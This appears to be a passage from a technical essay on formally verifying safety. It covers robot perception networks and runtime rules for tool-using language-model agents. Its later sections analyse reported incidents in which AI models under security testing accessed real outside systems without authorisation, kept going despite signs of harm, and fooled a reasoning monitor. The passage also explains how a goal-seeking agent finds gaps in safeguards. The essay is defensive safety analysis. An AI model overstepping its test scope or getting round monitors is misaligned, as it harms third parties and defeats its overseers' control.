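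Test encounters can also depend on each other. Suppose the robots collect all 300,000 encounters in a hospital with 200 staff, and whether the network recognises a person depends only on who that person is. The test then contains only 200 independent trials. Two hundred successes rule out only miss rates above about 1.5%, so the robot could still miss one visitor in a hundred.

The result also applies only to surroundings like those in the test. If the hospital introduces reflective gowns, 1% of people in the robot's path wear them, and the detector misses 1% of wearers, the gowns alone add 10⁻⁴ to the miss rate, ten times the entire budget. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs in a complex environment, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. Staging the encounters would speed up the test, but the organisers would then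 decide how often each situation occurs.

The accident budget also needs a justification. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a hazard study and a fault tree to connect an underwater robot's image classifier to the loss of a safe distance from pipes and cables. The researchers suggest that the robot should match human divers or remote operators, but note that data on how often humans fail at this task are lacking. Without such data, engineers can use the tree to divide a budget but not to set its size.

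### Proving a different property of the network

A verification tool can prove statements about a network if they concern only the numbers that go in and come out. The usual choice is local robustness. For a photograph x₀ in which the network correctly detects a person, this requires that

for every image x: if each pixel of x differs from x₀ by at most ε, the network also detects a person in x

This covers an enormous number of images, so tools work with ranges instead of testing images one by one. As a very small example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

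y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The tool must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the tool's first bound on y is 2, which is too loose. The tool then splits the range at zero. In each half, one of the terms is always 0, so y is at most 1 and the proof is complete. Real tools use tighter bounds, but they also have to split, and the number of cases can double with every neuron they split on.

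*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest comparison of such tools. Thirteen tools took part, and the problem set contained 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN, a long-running university project, won. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. Building a strong verifier therefore takes much less work than it used to, but engineers still have to supply the property to verify.

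The following tasks show what the properties look like:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The turning advice is acceptable for given ranges of five variables describing the aircraft. |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. |
| MetaRoom, recognition of indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The class stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres. |
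| VGGNet-16, recognition of photographs | 138 million | The class stays the same under small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. |

The aircraft networks come closest to what a fault tree needs. Their inputs describe the situation in the air, so an engineer can define a dangerous situation as a range of input values and prove that the network gives suitable advice for every input in that range. This is not possible for M, because its input is an image, and an engineer can't define the presence of a person as a range of pixel values.

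The robustness properties also cover only very small changes. At 1 metre per second, the delivery robot moves 0.01 millimetres in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Another task uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. It requires at least one of the network's boxes to still identify the same object after a small disturbance. A person turning sideways or putting on a hat changes the image far more than any of these properties allow.

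Even these modest guarantees are hard to obtain. One set of tasks uses networks that researchers trained to be verifiable. The most accurate one for which they report a guarantee classified 85.4% of small photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.3% against changes of 2/255 per pixel. The robot's target for M, by comparison, is 99.999%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

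A robust classifier can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of one that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore count only answers that match the true label, and they weight each region of images by how often the robot is likely to encounter it. They give a whole region one label because, in common image datasets, pictures of different things are usually much further apart than the changes that robustness studies consider. A small region around a photograph of a pipe should therefore contain only pictures of a pipe.

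This connects robustness to the failure probability that a fault tree needs, but the weights come from images the researchers collected, so rare situations remain a problem. Their experiments also show that a more robust network isn't always more reliable. For a ground robot that recognises traffic signs, training against deliberately disturbed images cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that a loss this large can cancel out the benefit of robustness.

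### Proving that the whole loop is safe

Another approach is to verify the network together with the machine it controls. For the delivery robot, a proof might show that from any starting distance between 2 and 5 metres, the robot stops before it reaches the person. This property is much closer to G ¬H than robustness is.

The tool starts with the set of all possible initial states and calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach one step later. It repeats this for each step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated sets also include states that the system never reaches.

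Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER in *Closing the Loop*. It adapts the methods of the competition tools to this task, and can split a problem by the network's neurons or by the machine's state at an intermediate step. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. Four of the requirements were false, and CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. No competing tool solved a problem that CLIPPER could not. CLIPPER proved the requirement for a cruise control system in half a second, while the other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. It failed on a four-rotor drone and a docking spacecraft, and Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle.

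The controllers in these problems receive variables such as position and speed directly. For the delivery robot, this would mean giving the controller the person's exact position, which assumes that M never happens. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few closed-loop studies deal directly with camera images, because images are unstructured and contain many variables.

Some researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates an image from the machine's state. The tool can then follow the whole loop from the distance to the image, the command, and the next distance. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) tests this on a simulated braking car and three simple control tasks. Its generator produces exactly one image for each state, which makes the analysis easier but means a person at a given distance always looks the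 same. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds hidden variables that let the image vary.

It is hard to determine how much these variables can represent. One of the competition's tasks combines such a generator with the controller of a taxiing aircraft. The generator has two inputs for the aircraft's position and heading, and two more that must represent every change in the surroundings. A proof about this system covers all the images that the generator can produce from those four numbers. To apply the proof to a real aircraft, somebody would have to show that the generator can produce every image the real camera might take, and no formula defines those images either. For the delivery robot, the proof would not cover a person whom the generator cannot draw, just as the fault tree did not cover the porter's trolley.

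### Adding a fallback that engineers can verify

Engineers can also add a second detector instead of verifying the network. M then becomes the output of an AND gate whose inputs are N, "the network misses the person", and L, "the second detector misses the person". The minimal cut set {P, M} becomes {P, N, L}, and preventing L is enough to exclude this cut set.

This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, in which a simple component that engineers can verify monitors a more capable one that they cannot. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply it to automated cars. Their second detector uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and groups the measured points into objects by geometric rules. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

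y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The detector doesn't need to know what a person is, so the derivation that stopped at M can continue. L can occur only if the obstacle is too low for its distance or one of the detector's assumptions fails. If k were 0.03 and b were 0.1 metres, the detector would be certain to find anything at least 25 centimetres high at a distance of 5 metres. That includes a standing visitor but perhaps not one who has fallen. The formula also limits the car's speed, because a faster car has to detect obstacles from further away, where they must be taller.

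The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. It still applies if an obstacle moves away, but not if it crosses the car's path or approaches. This limitation may be acceptable on a motorway with separate carriageways. In a hospital corridor, people regularly walk towards a robot, so the guarantee would not apply to many important encounters.

Where the guarantee doesn't apply, the AND gate can still reduce the probability of an accident. If the network misses 1 person in 100 and the lidar detector misses 1 in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives the required 1 in 100,000. Testing the two detectors separately at 95% confidence would take about 300 and 3,000 encounters without a miss, respectively, instead of 300,000.

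The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent. In general, the probability that both detectors miss is

Pr(N ∧ L) = Pr(N) × Pr(L, given N)

If the lidar detector misses 10% of the people whom the network misses, perhaps because both have trouble detecting people crouching behind a trolley, the combined miss rate is 1 in 1,000. To measure the second factor directly, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 people whom the network missed and find that the lidar detector caught them all. At one network miss per 100 encounters, that takes 300,000 encounters, the same number that the second detector was supposed to avoid. The entire saving therefore depends on assuming that the two detectors fail independently, which needs its own justification, such as the use of sensors with different physical weaknesses.

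Simplex designs can be overcautious. The predecessor of this system, Perception Simplex, braked for obstacles in neighbouring lanes because its safety layer had no information about lane positions. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer use the lane boundaries that the unverified driving network detects. To analyse the effect on the guarantee, they extend the fault tree to a graph in which a fault spreads along each connection with a certain probability. An earlier fault tree for Perception Simplex is the special case in which faults always spread.

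Let f₁ be the probability that a fault in lane detection reaches the car's planner directly, f₂ the same probability for obstacle detection, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The planner then fails with these probabilities:

| What is faulty | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
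| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The zero in the second row represents the guarantee, and the new connection preserves it. But if both functions are faulty, the safety layer may place a missed obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. The size of this additional risk, which Bansal and colleagues describe as marginal, depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability of failure rises from 0.2 to 0.56.

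The researchers permit the connection only if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, which they define as having no path from one to the other in the graph. The safety layer may not use anything that also feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then disable both detectors. But two functions that share an input also have no path between them, so the definition counts them as independent even though a fault in that input can affect both. In the test system, a single driving model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could spoil both at once. They avoid this case by assuming that lane detection is correct.

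They tested the design in simulation by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car behaved as if it had missed a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs when it used the network alone, but stopped in time in every run with either Simplex version. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed 10% of the runs and the new version 70%. In a different simulator, the safety layer alerted a planner to the missed obstacle so that it could find another route, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. These results show that the fallback works when obstacle detection alone fails, but they provide no evidence about how often both detectors would fail together.

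### Breaking the leaf down further

A fallback adds a second leaf next to the network's, but N itself still has nothing beneath it. Burton's causal model suggests how to continue. It traces a failure through five stages, which for the delivery robot might be:

1. Cause: the training photographs include few people in wheelchairs.
2. Insufficiency: the network has learned to recognise people mainly by their upright shape.
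3. Triggering input: a visitor in a wheelchair enters the corridor.
4. Error: the network reports that the path is clear.
5. Failure: no later processing step corrects the error, and the flag stays down.

In a fault tree, this becomes an AND gate with the insufficiency, the trigger and the lack of a correction as its inputs. An OR gate above it would combine all such chains. The OR gate is complete only if the analyst has found every insufficiency in the network, and nobody can list them all. Adding an "any other trigger" input makes the gate complete by definition, but the analyst then learns nothing from the check, as with the check on the pressure tank's relay.

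An incomplete breakdown can still produce safety conditions, because the robot can observe some triggers. Suppose that testing shows the network often misses people in dim light. A light sensor can measure this, and the program controls the speed, so the method of Torrini and colleagues gives a rule of the familiar form:

G ¬(dim light ∧ driving fast)

Burton similarly suggests reducing a vehicle's speed in certain weather and using a runtime check to recognise inputs unlike the training data. No sensor on the robot reports whether a wheelchair is present, so this trigger calls for more training photographs or a second detector.

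The model also helps engineers decide which errors to work on first. Burton notes that later processing can filter out occasional errors but has more difficulty with errors in consecutive images, as in the example of the faded runway signs. False negatives can also be harder to catch than false positives, because a check can detect a phantom person by implausible movement, but a missed person leaves nothing in the output to check. In Burton's pedestrian detector example, the runtime measure against misses caused by poor generalisation is comparison with other sensor data, which again relies on the AND gate's independence assumption.

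Each time engineers find and deal with a trigger, the robot becomes more likely to get through 300,000 encounters without a miss. The test still requires 300,000 encounters, because it also has to cover the triggers that nobody has found.

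## Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out by calling tools, such as a booking system, a file manager or a code interpreter. Formulas are easier to write for an agent than for the delivery robot's detector, even though the agent's network is much larger and its input can be any text. This is because every tool call has a name, arguments and a result that another program can record. A formula can refer to the calls an agent makes and their order, but not to the agent's reasons, which are as hard to define as a person's appearance in a camera image.

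### Rules about plans

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ), each using one of the agent's tools. A plan safety property is a temporal-logic formula about these actions and the states in which they occur.

Unlike a robot that runs indefinitely, an agent carrying out a plan eventually stops, so F φ is false if φ has not occurred by then. The rule "after writing a file, read it back", or G (write ⇒ F read), is therefore either true or false at the end of the task.

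Many rules concern order. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, formalise one from an airline's policy: before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. With cᵣ for "the agent cancels reservation r" and kᵣ for "a check on r confirms this", the rule amounts to

for every reservation r: ¬cᵣ W kᵣ

If the rule omitted "for every", a check on one reservation would allow the agent to cancel all the others. Like the robot's self-test formula, the rule stops applying after the first successful check, so the agent could still cancel if the passenger boarded a flight after that check.

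Two agents can make identical tool calls for different reasons. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a scenario in which an agent that screens conversations flags the ones it should, but does so in pursuit of its own goals. No property of its actions can reveal this until the actions change. Many failures start in the agent's reasoning. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) attributes 143 of 170 unsafe episodes to four main causes: weak reasoning about authority, giving in to an attacker's pressure, misreading the context and not thinking through the consequences. A rule about tool calls can stop the resulting action only if somebody anticipated that action.

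### Checking before and during execution

A check before execution requires a complete plan, but it covers the whole plan and can reject it before anything irreversible happens. A check during execution examines each call just before it takes effect. This suits agents that decide as they go, although the monitor cannot evaluate calls not yet generated. Dantas and colleagues also list checks after execution, which help with auditing but come too late to prevent harm.

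*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that apply during execution. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule for a household robot is triggered when the agent is about to pour a liquid. It checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the agent if the target is not listed. Other possible responses are to ask the user or have the model re-evaluate the action.

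The rules caught more than 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run, and they prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of household task. The household agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, and the checks took milliseconds. But the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results show that the language can express such rules, but are weaker evidence of how well it would handle risks that nobody has described.

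Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, checks both the plan and each call. The model writes its plan in a small programming language, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every call has valid arguments, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels any booking less than 24 hours old without checking for flights already taken. The model has up to eight retries to repair a rejected plan. The model may depart from even a verified plan, so a monitor also blocks any call that would break a rule, and the plan shows the model how to continue.

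He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. They also ran AgentSpec on the same tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Enforcement | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | none | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | $0.32 |
| | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 7 | $0.34 |
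| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | $0.80 |
| Retail orders | none | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | $0.37 |
| | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 13 | $0.38 |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | none | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | $0.97 |
| | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 30 | $0.93 |
| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 | $0.43 |

The zero violation counts show that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the whole policy. A violation is a breach of one of the formulas, and the monitor blocks every call that would breach one. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative because they depend on whether the agent achieved the intended outcome.

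In a separate comparison on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plan alone raised the share of runs without a violation from 74% to 80%. Dividing plans into reusable parts left this share unchanged, and adding the monitor brought it to 100%. Verifying the plan matters more for obligations, because a monitor that only blocks calls cannot make an agent read a file back, whereas Soteria rejects a plan that omits that step.

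### The cost of enforcement

The survey's most prominent finding about enforcement is the "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues report that a monitor in one study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They conclude that enforcement reduces the number of tasks agents complete safely because a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route.

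The original figures do not support this conclusion. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, also tested agents with no verifier, and their safe success was just as low:

| Model and task | All successes, without → with verifier | Safe successes, without → with verifier | Tokens used with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
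| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The verifier's clear drawback is the extra computation it requires. Most of the unsafe successes involved made-up identifiers, and these also occurred without a verifier. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so an unmonitored agent looked up "John Doe" with an invented postcode, and the test environment accepted it. The study used two small models, and the verifier was a language model, so stronger agents and exact rules may produce different results.

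Enforcement can help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple fixed checks raised task success in one benchmark by blocking actions that would have irreversibly corrupted the data. Soteria's airline and retail results are similar. On file and document tasks, however, Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, although more than half of its successes without Soteria had broken a rule.

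All these figures are provisional. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medicine. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. These seven include the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains. The other two received "moderate", including the claim that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark of 2,000 tests.

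### Where the rules come from

Most of the rules come from existing documents or from lists of known risks. He et al. had a language model draft formulas from the benchmarks' policy documents, then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces temporal rules on agent "skills", packaged abilities that usually come with written limits on their use. For AgentSpec, the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from example risks, and these rules caught 87.26% of the risky code.

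A policy document rarely covers every way an agent could cause harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain, revealing what the appointment is for. Every tool works correctly, and an ordinary scheduling policy might not mention such disclosures.

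The method starts from STPA. The analyst lists the people the agent affects, what each of them values and how they could lose it, and then works out which behaviour would cause the loss. For the calendar agent, this gives two rules. The data rule is that an email must not contain information that is private to somebody other than the recipient. The ordering rule is that each change to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

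Read literally, the second rule is impossible to follow when there are two attendees, because an agent that makes one call at a time can send only one email directly after the change. It probably means that the agent must send all the emails before it changes anything else. With u for "the agent changes an event" and mᵢ for "the agent emails attendee i", this is

for every attendee i: G (u ⇒ X (¬u U mᵢ))

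The operator U is the right choice here because, unlike W, it does not let the agent finish without sending the email.

Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model left out the rules, and found none when it included them. With the rules in place, the agent still had safe ways to reschedule a meeting. Doshi and colleagues have not yet enforced the rules on a working agent. The rule about private data also requires reliable labels for what is private, and they want tools to supply those labels.

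Other researchers have used STPA with varying precision. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) derives 29 principles by applying it to a language-model tool for hazard analysis, and ties each principle to a place in the tool's code that enforces it. By contrast, one constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. This constraint has the form G φ, but somebody would still have to define φ.

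Fault trees are rare in research on language-model agents, and no published work appears to derive a temporal property for such an agent from one. The closest work, Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), combines the conditions for a large-scale compromise with AND and OR, but uses "cut set" to mean a set of defences that blocks every route to compromise.

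### A fault tree for the 2026 incidents

A recent series of accidents shows what such a derivation could look like. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

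The following fault tree is an original construction based on that account, not Anthropic's own. Its top event is T, "the agent under test acts on a real outside system", and it has five basic events:

- N: a connection to the outside is open.
- B: no safeguard blocks the action.
- D: the model discounts evidence that its surroundings are real.
- S: the model accepts that a system is real but wrongly assumes that it is within the scope of the test.
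- R: the model goes ahead although it recognises that it may harm a real system.

With L for "the model launches an action against an outside system", the gates are

T = N ∧ B ∧ L  
L = D ∨ S ∨ R

The minimal cut sets are {N, B, D}, {N, B, S} and {N, B, R}. B was true in all four incidents by design, since such tests normally run without the safeguards of released models. D fits Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, while S fits Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company. The second gate may be incomplete. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not yet investigated that incident in as much depth as the others.

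N belongs to every cut set, so completeness of the top gate is enough to derive a safety condition:

T ⇒ N ∧ B ∧ L ⇒ N

G ¬N therefore guarantees G ¬T. The gap in the second gate does not affect this result, because the argument does not use D, S or R. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated.

In terms of what the tester can see and change, N is observable and controllable. The condition becomes a rule about network traffic:

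G (connection ⇒ approved destination)

Engineers can check this rule without knowing anything about the model. The network's configuration is finite, so a program can follow every permitted connection from the agent's machine, including those that pass through other machines, and report any path that leads out. A monitor at the network boundary can enforce the same rule during the test. A single check at the start is weaker, as with the robot's self-test, because somebody may open a connection later.

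The tree should also record how N can come about. The four incidents show only misconfiguration, and a gate that listed only that cause would be incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. When testers grant access on purpose, G ¬N is false from the start, and they need a list of the outside systems that the model may use.

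### Why the model's belief yields only a rate

A property matching D would have to forbid the model from treating a real system as simulated when the evidence shows that it is real, but no variable in the agent records what the model believes. The model's written reasoning is an obvious substitute. In July, Anthropic concluded from such reasoning that the models had thought they were in a simulation, but in September it withdrew that claim as too strong.

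Experiments with Mythos 5 gave several reasons for doubt. Other copies of the model, shown individual results from the incident without the context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results suggest that R may have been the more important cause, and that a formula about the model's stated belief would have tested the wrong event.

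The remaining step is to measure how often the model acts. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates are for L, not D. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

The rates also depend heavily on the situation. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 run in 23,500. This figure is compatible with the replication's because the replication had no solution within the permitted scope, and it is unclear how many of the 141,000 runs combined an open connection with a reason to look outside. Neither figure gives the probability to use in the fault tree for the next test.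 Anthropic's earlier testing had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

### Actions and events without fixed definitions

The network rule works because a connection is easy to define, but many other rules for agents depend on events that are harder to define. A booking agent may have a dozen tools, but an agent with a code interpreter can delete a file using countless different programs, and a rule that looks for a particular command will miss some of them. It is safer to define the event by its effect, such as the file's disappearance, detected at a boundary that every action has to cross. But *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) warns that an agent with its own credentials for an outside service can bypass the boundary. Doshi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by considering only agents with a narrow task, because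 they find it difficult to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents.

Rules for tool calls must also distinguish between the system permitting an action, the action taking effect, and the agent learning that it did. For example, a rule against refunding twice has to count refunds rather than confirmations, because the reply to a refund request can get lost after the refund goes through. Rules about the order of actions don't catch harm in the content of a call. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) can stop an agent from releasing software before a human approves it, but not from including a secret in a call that the workflow permits.

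Some events never appear in the record. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and Basagiannis (2026) replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through a temporal-logic monitor. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so checking a rule such as "no payment without prior approval" could do little more than flag every payment. In the Anthropic incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, so event S had no exact definition.

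Researchers also classify failures differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides them into failures of reasoning, control flow and action, whereas *ForesightSafety-SAGE* groups them by causes such as weak reasoning about authority. The two schemes could put the same run under different headings, which makes it hard to reuse a leaf event or its measured rate in another tree. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a type of failure that existing labels do not cover. In 45% of the hand-crafted failures in one collection, a content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

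A new model can change the results even if the rules stay the same. In the tests by He and colleagues, the share of runs without a violation under AgentSpec ranged from 46.5% to 93%, depending on the model and benchmark. Both extremes come from the files benchmark, where GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share but completed only 2.3% of the tasks, while Opus 4.6 had the lowest and completed 27.9%. An agent that completes few tasks may also have fewer opportunities to break a rule. Rates for events such as L therefore have to be measured again for each new model, but the network rule stays valid because it doesn't refer to the model.

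### Agents that look for another way

If N, B and L each had a probability of 1 in 100 and were independent, the top event would have a probability of 1 in a million. That calculation suits a machine whose parts fail at random, but not a capable agent, which tries another way when it cannot reach its goal, as Mythos 5 did repeatedly during its incident.

Suppose a safeguard covers 100 possible routes and has a 1% chance of a gap on each, independently of the others. An agent that tries one route at random finds a gap 1% of the time. An agent that tries all of them finds one with probability

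1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The safeguard is the same in both cases. The search has in effect replaced the single event "this route is open" with an OR gate that has 100 inputs.

The agent's pursuit of its goal can also affect several branches of the tree at once. It makes L more likely, can cause N if the agent breaks out of its environment, and can influence B. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was persuaded by the same reasoning the model used to dismiss signs that the situation was real. A second model that reads the first one's explanations is therefore a poor choice for an independent input to an AND gate. Anthropic found that the safeguards in one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

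This problem does not affect the derivation of G ¬N, because the derivation does not multiply any probabilities. It requires only that N never occurs, whatever the agent does. To prove that, the engineer must let the modeled agent send any message at any time, as Torrini and colleagues let uncontrollable events happen whenever they are possible. The proof then covers an agent that searches for a way around its constraints as well as one that makes random mistakes.

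It does not cover a connection missing from the model of the network. In the delivery robot's corridor, the porter's trolley causes an accident only if it happens to hit the robot at the wrong moment, but an agent with a task to finish may find the missing connection because it is looking for one.
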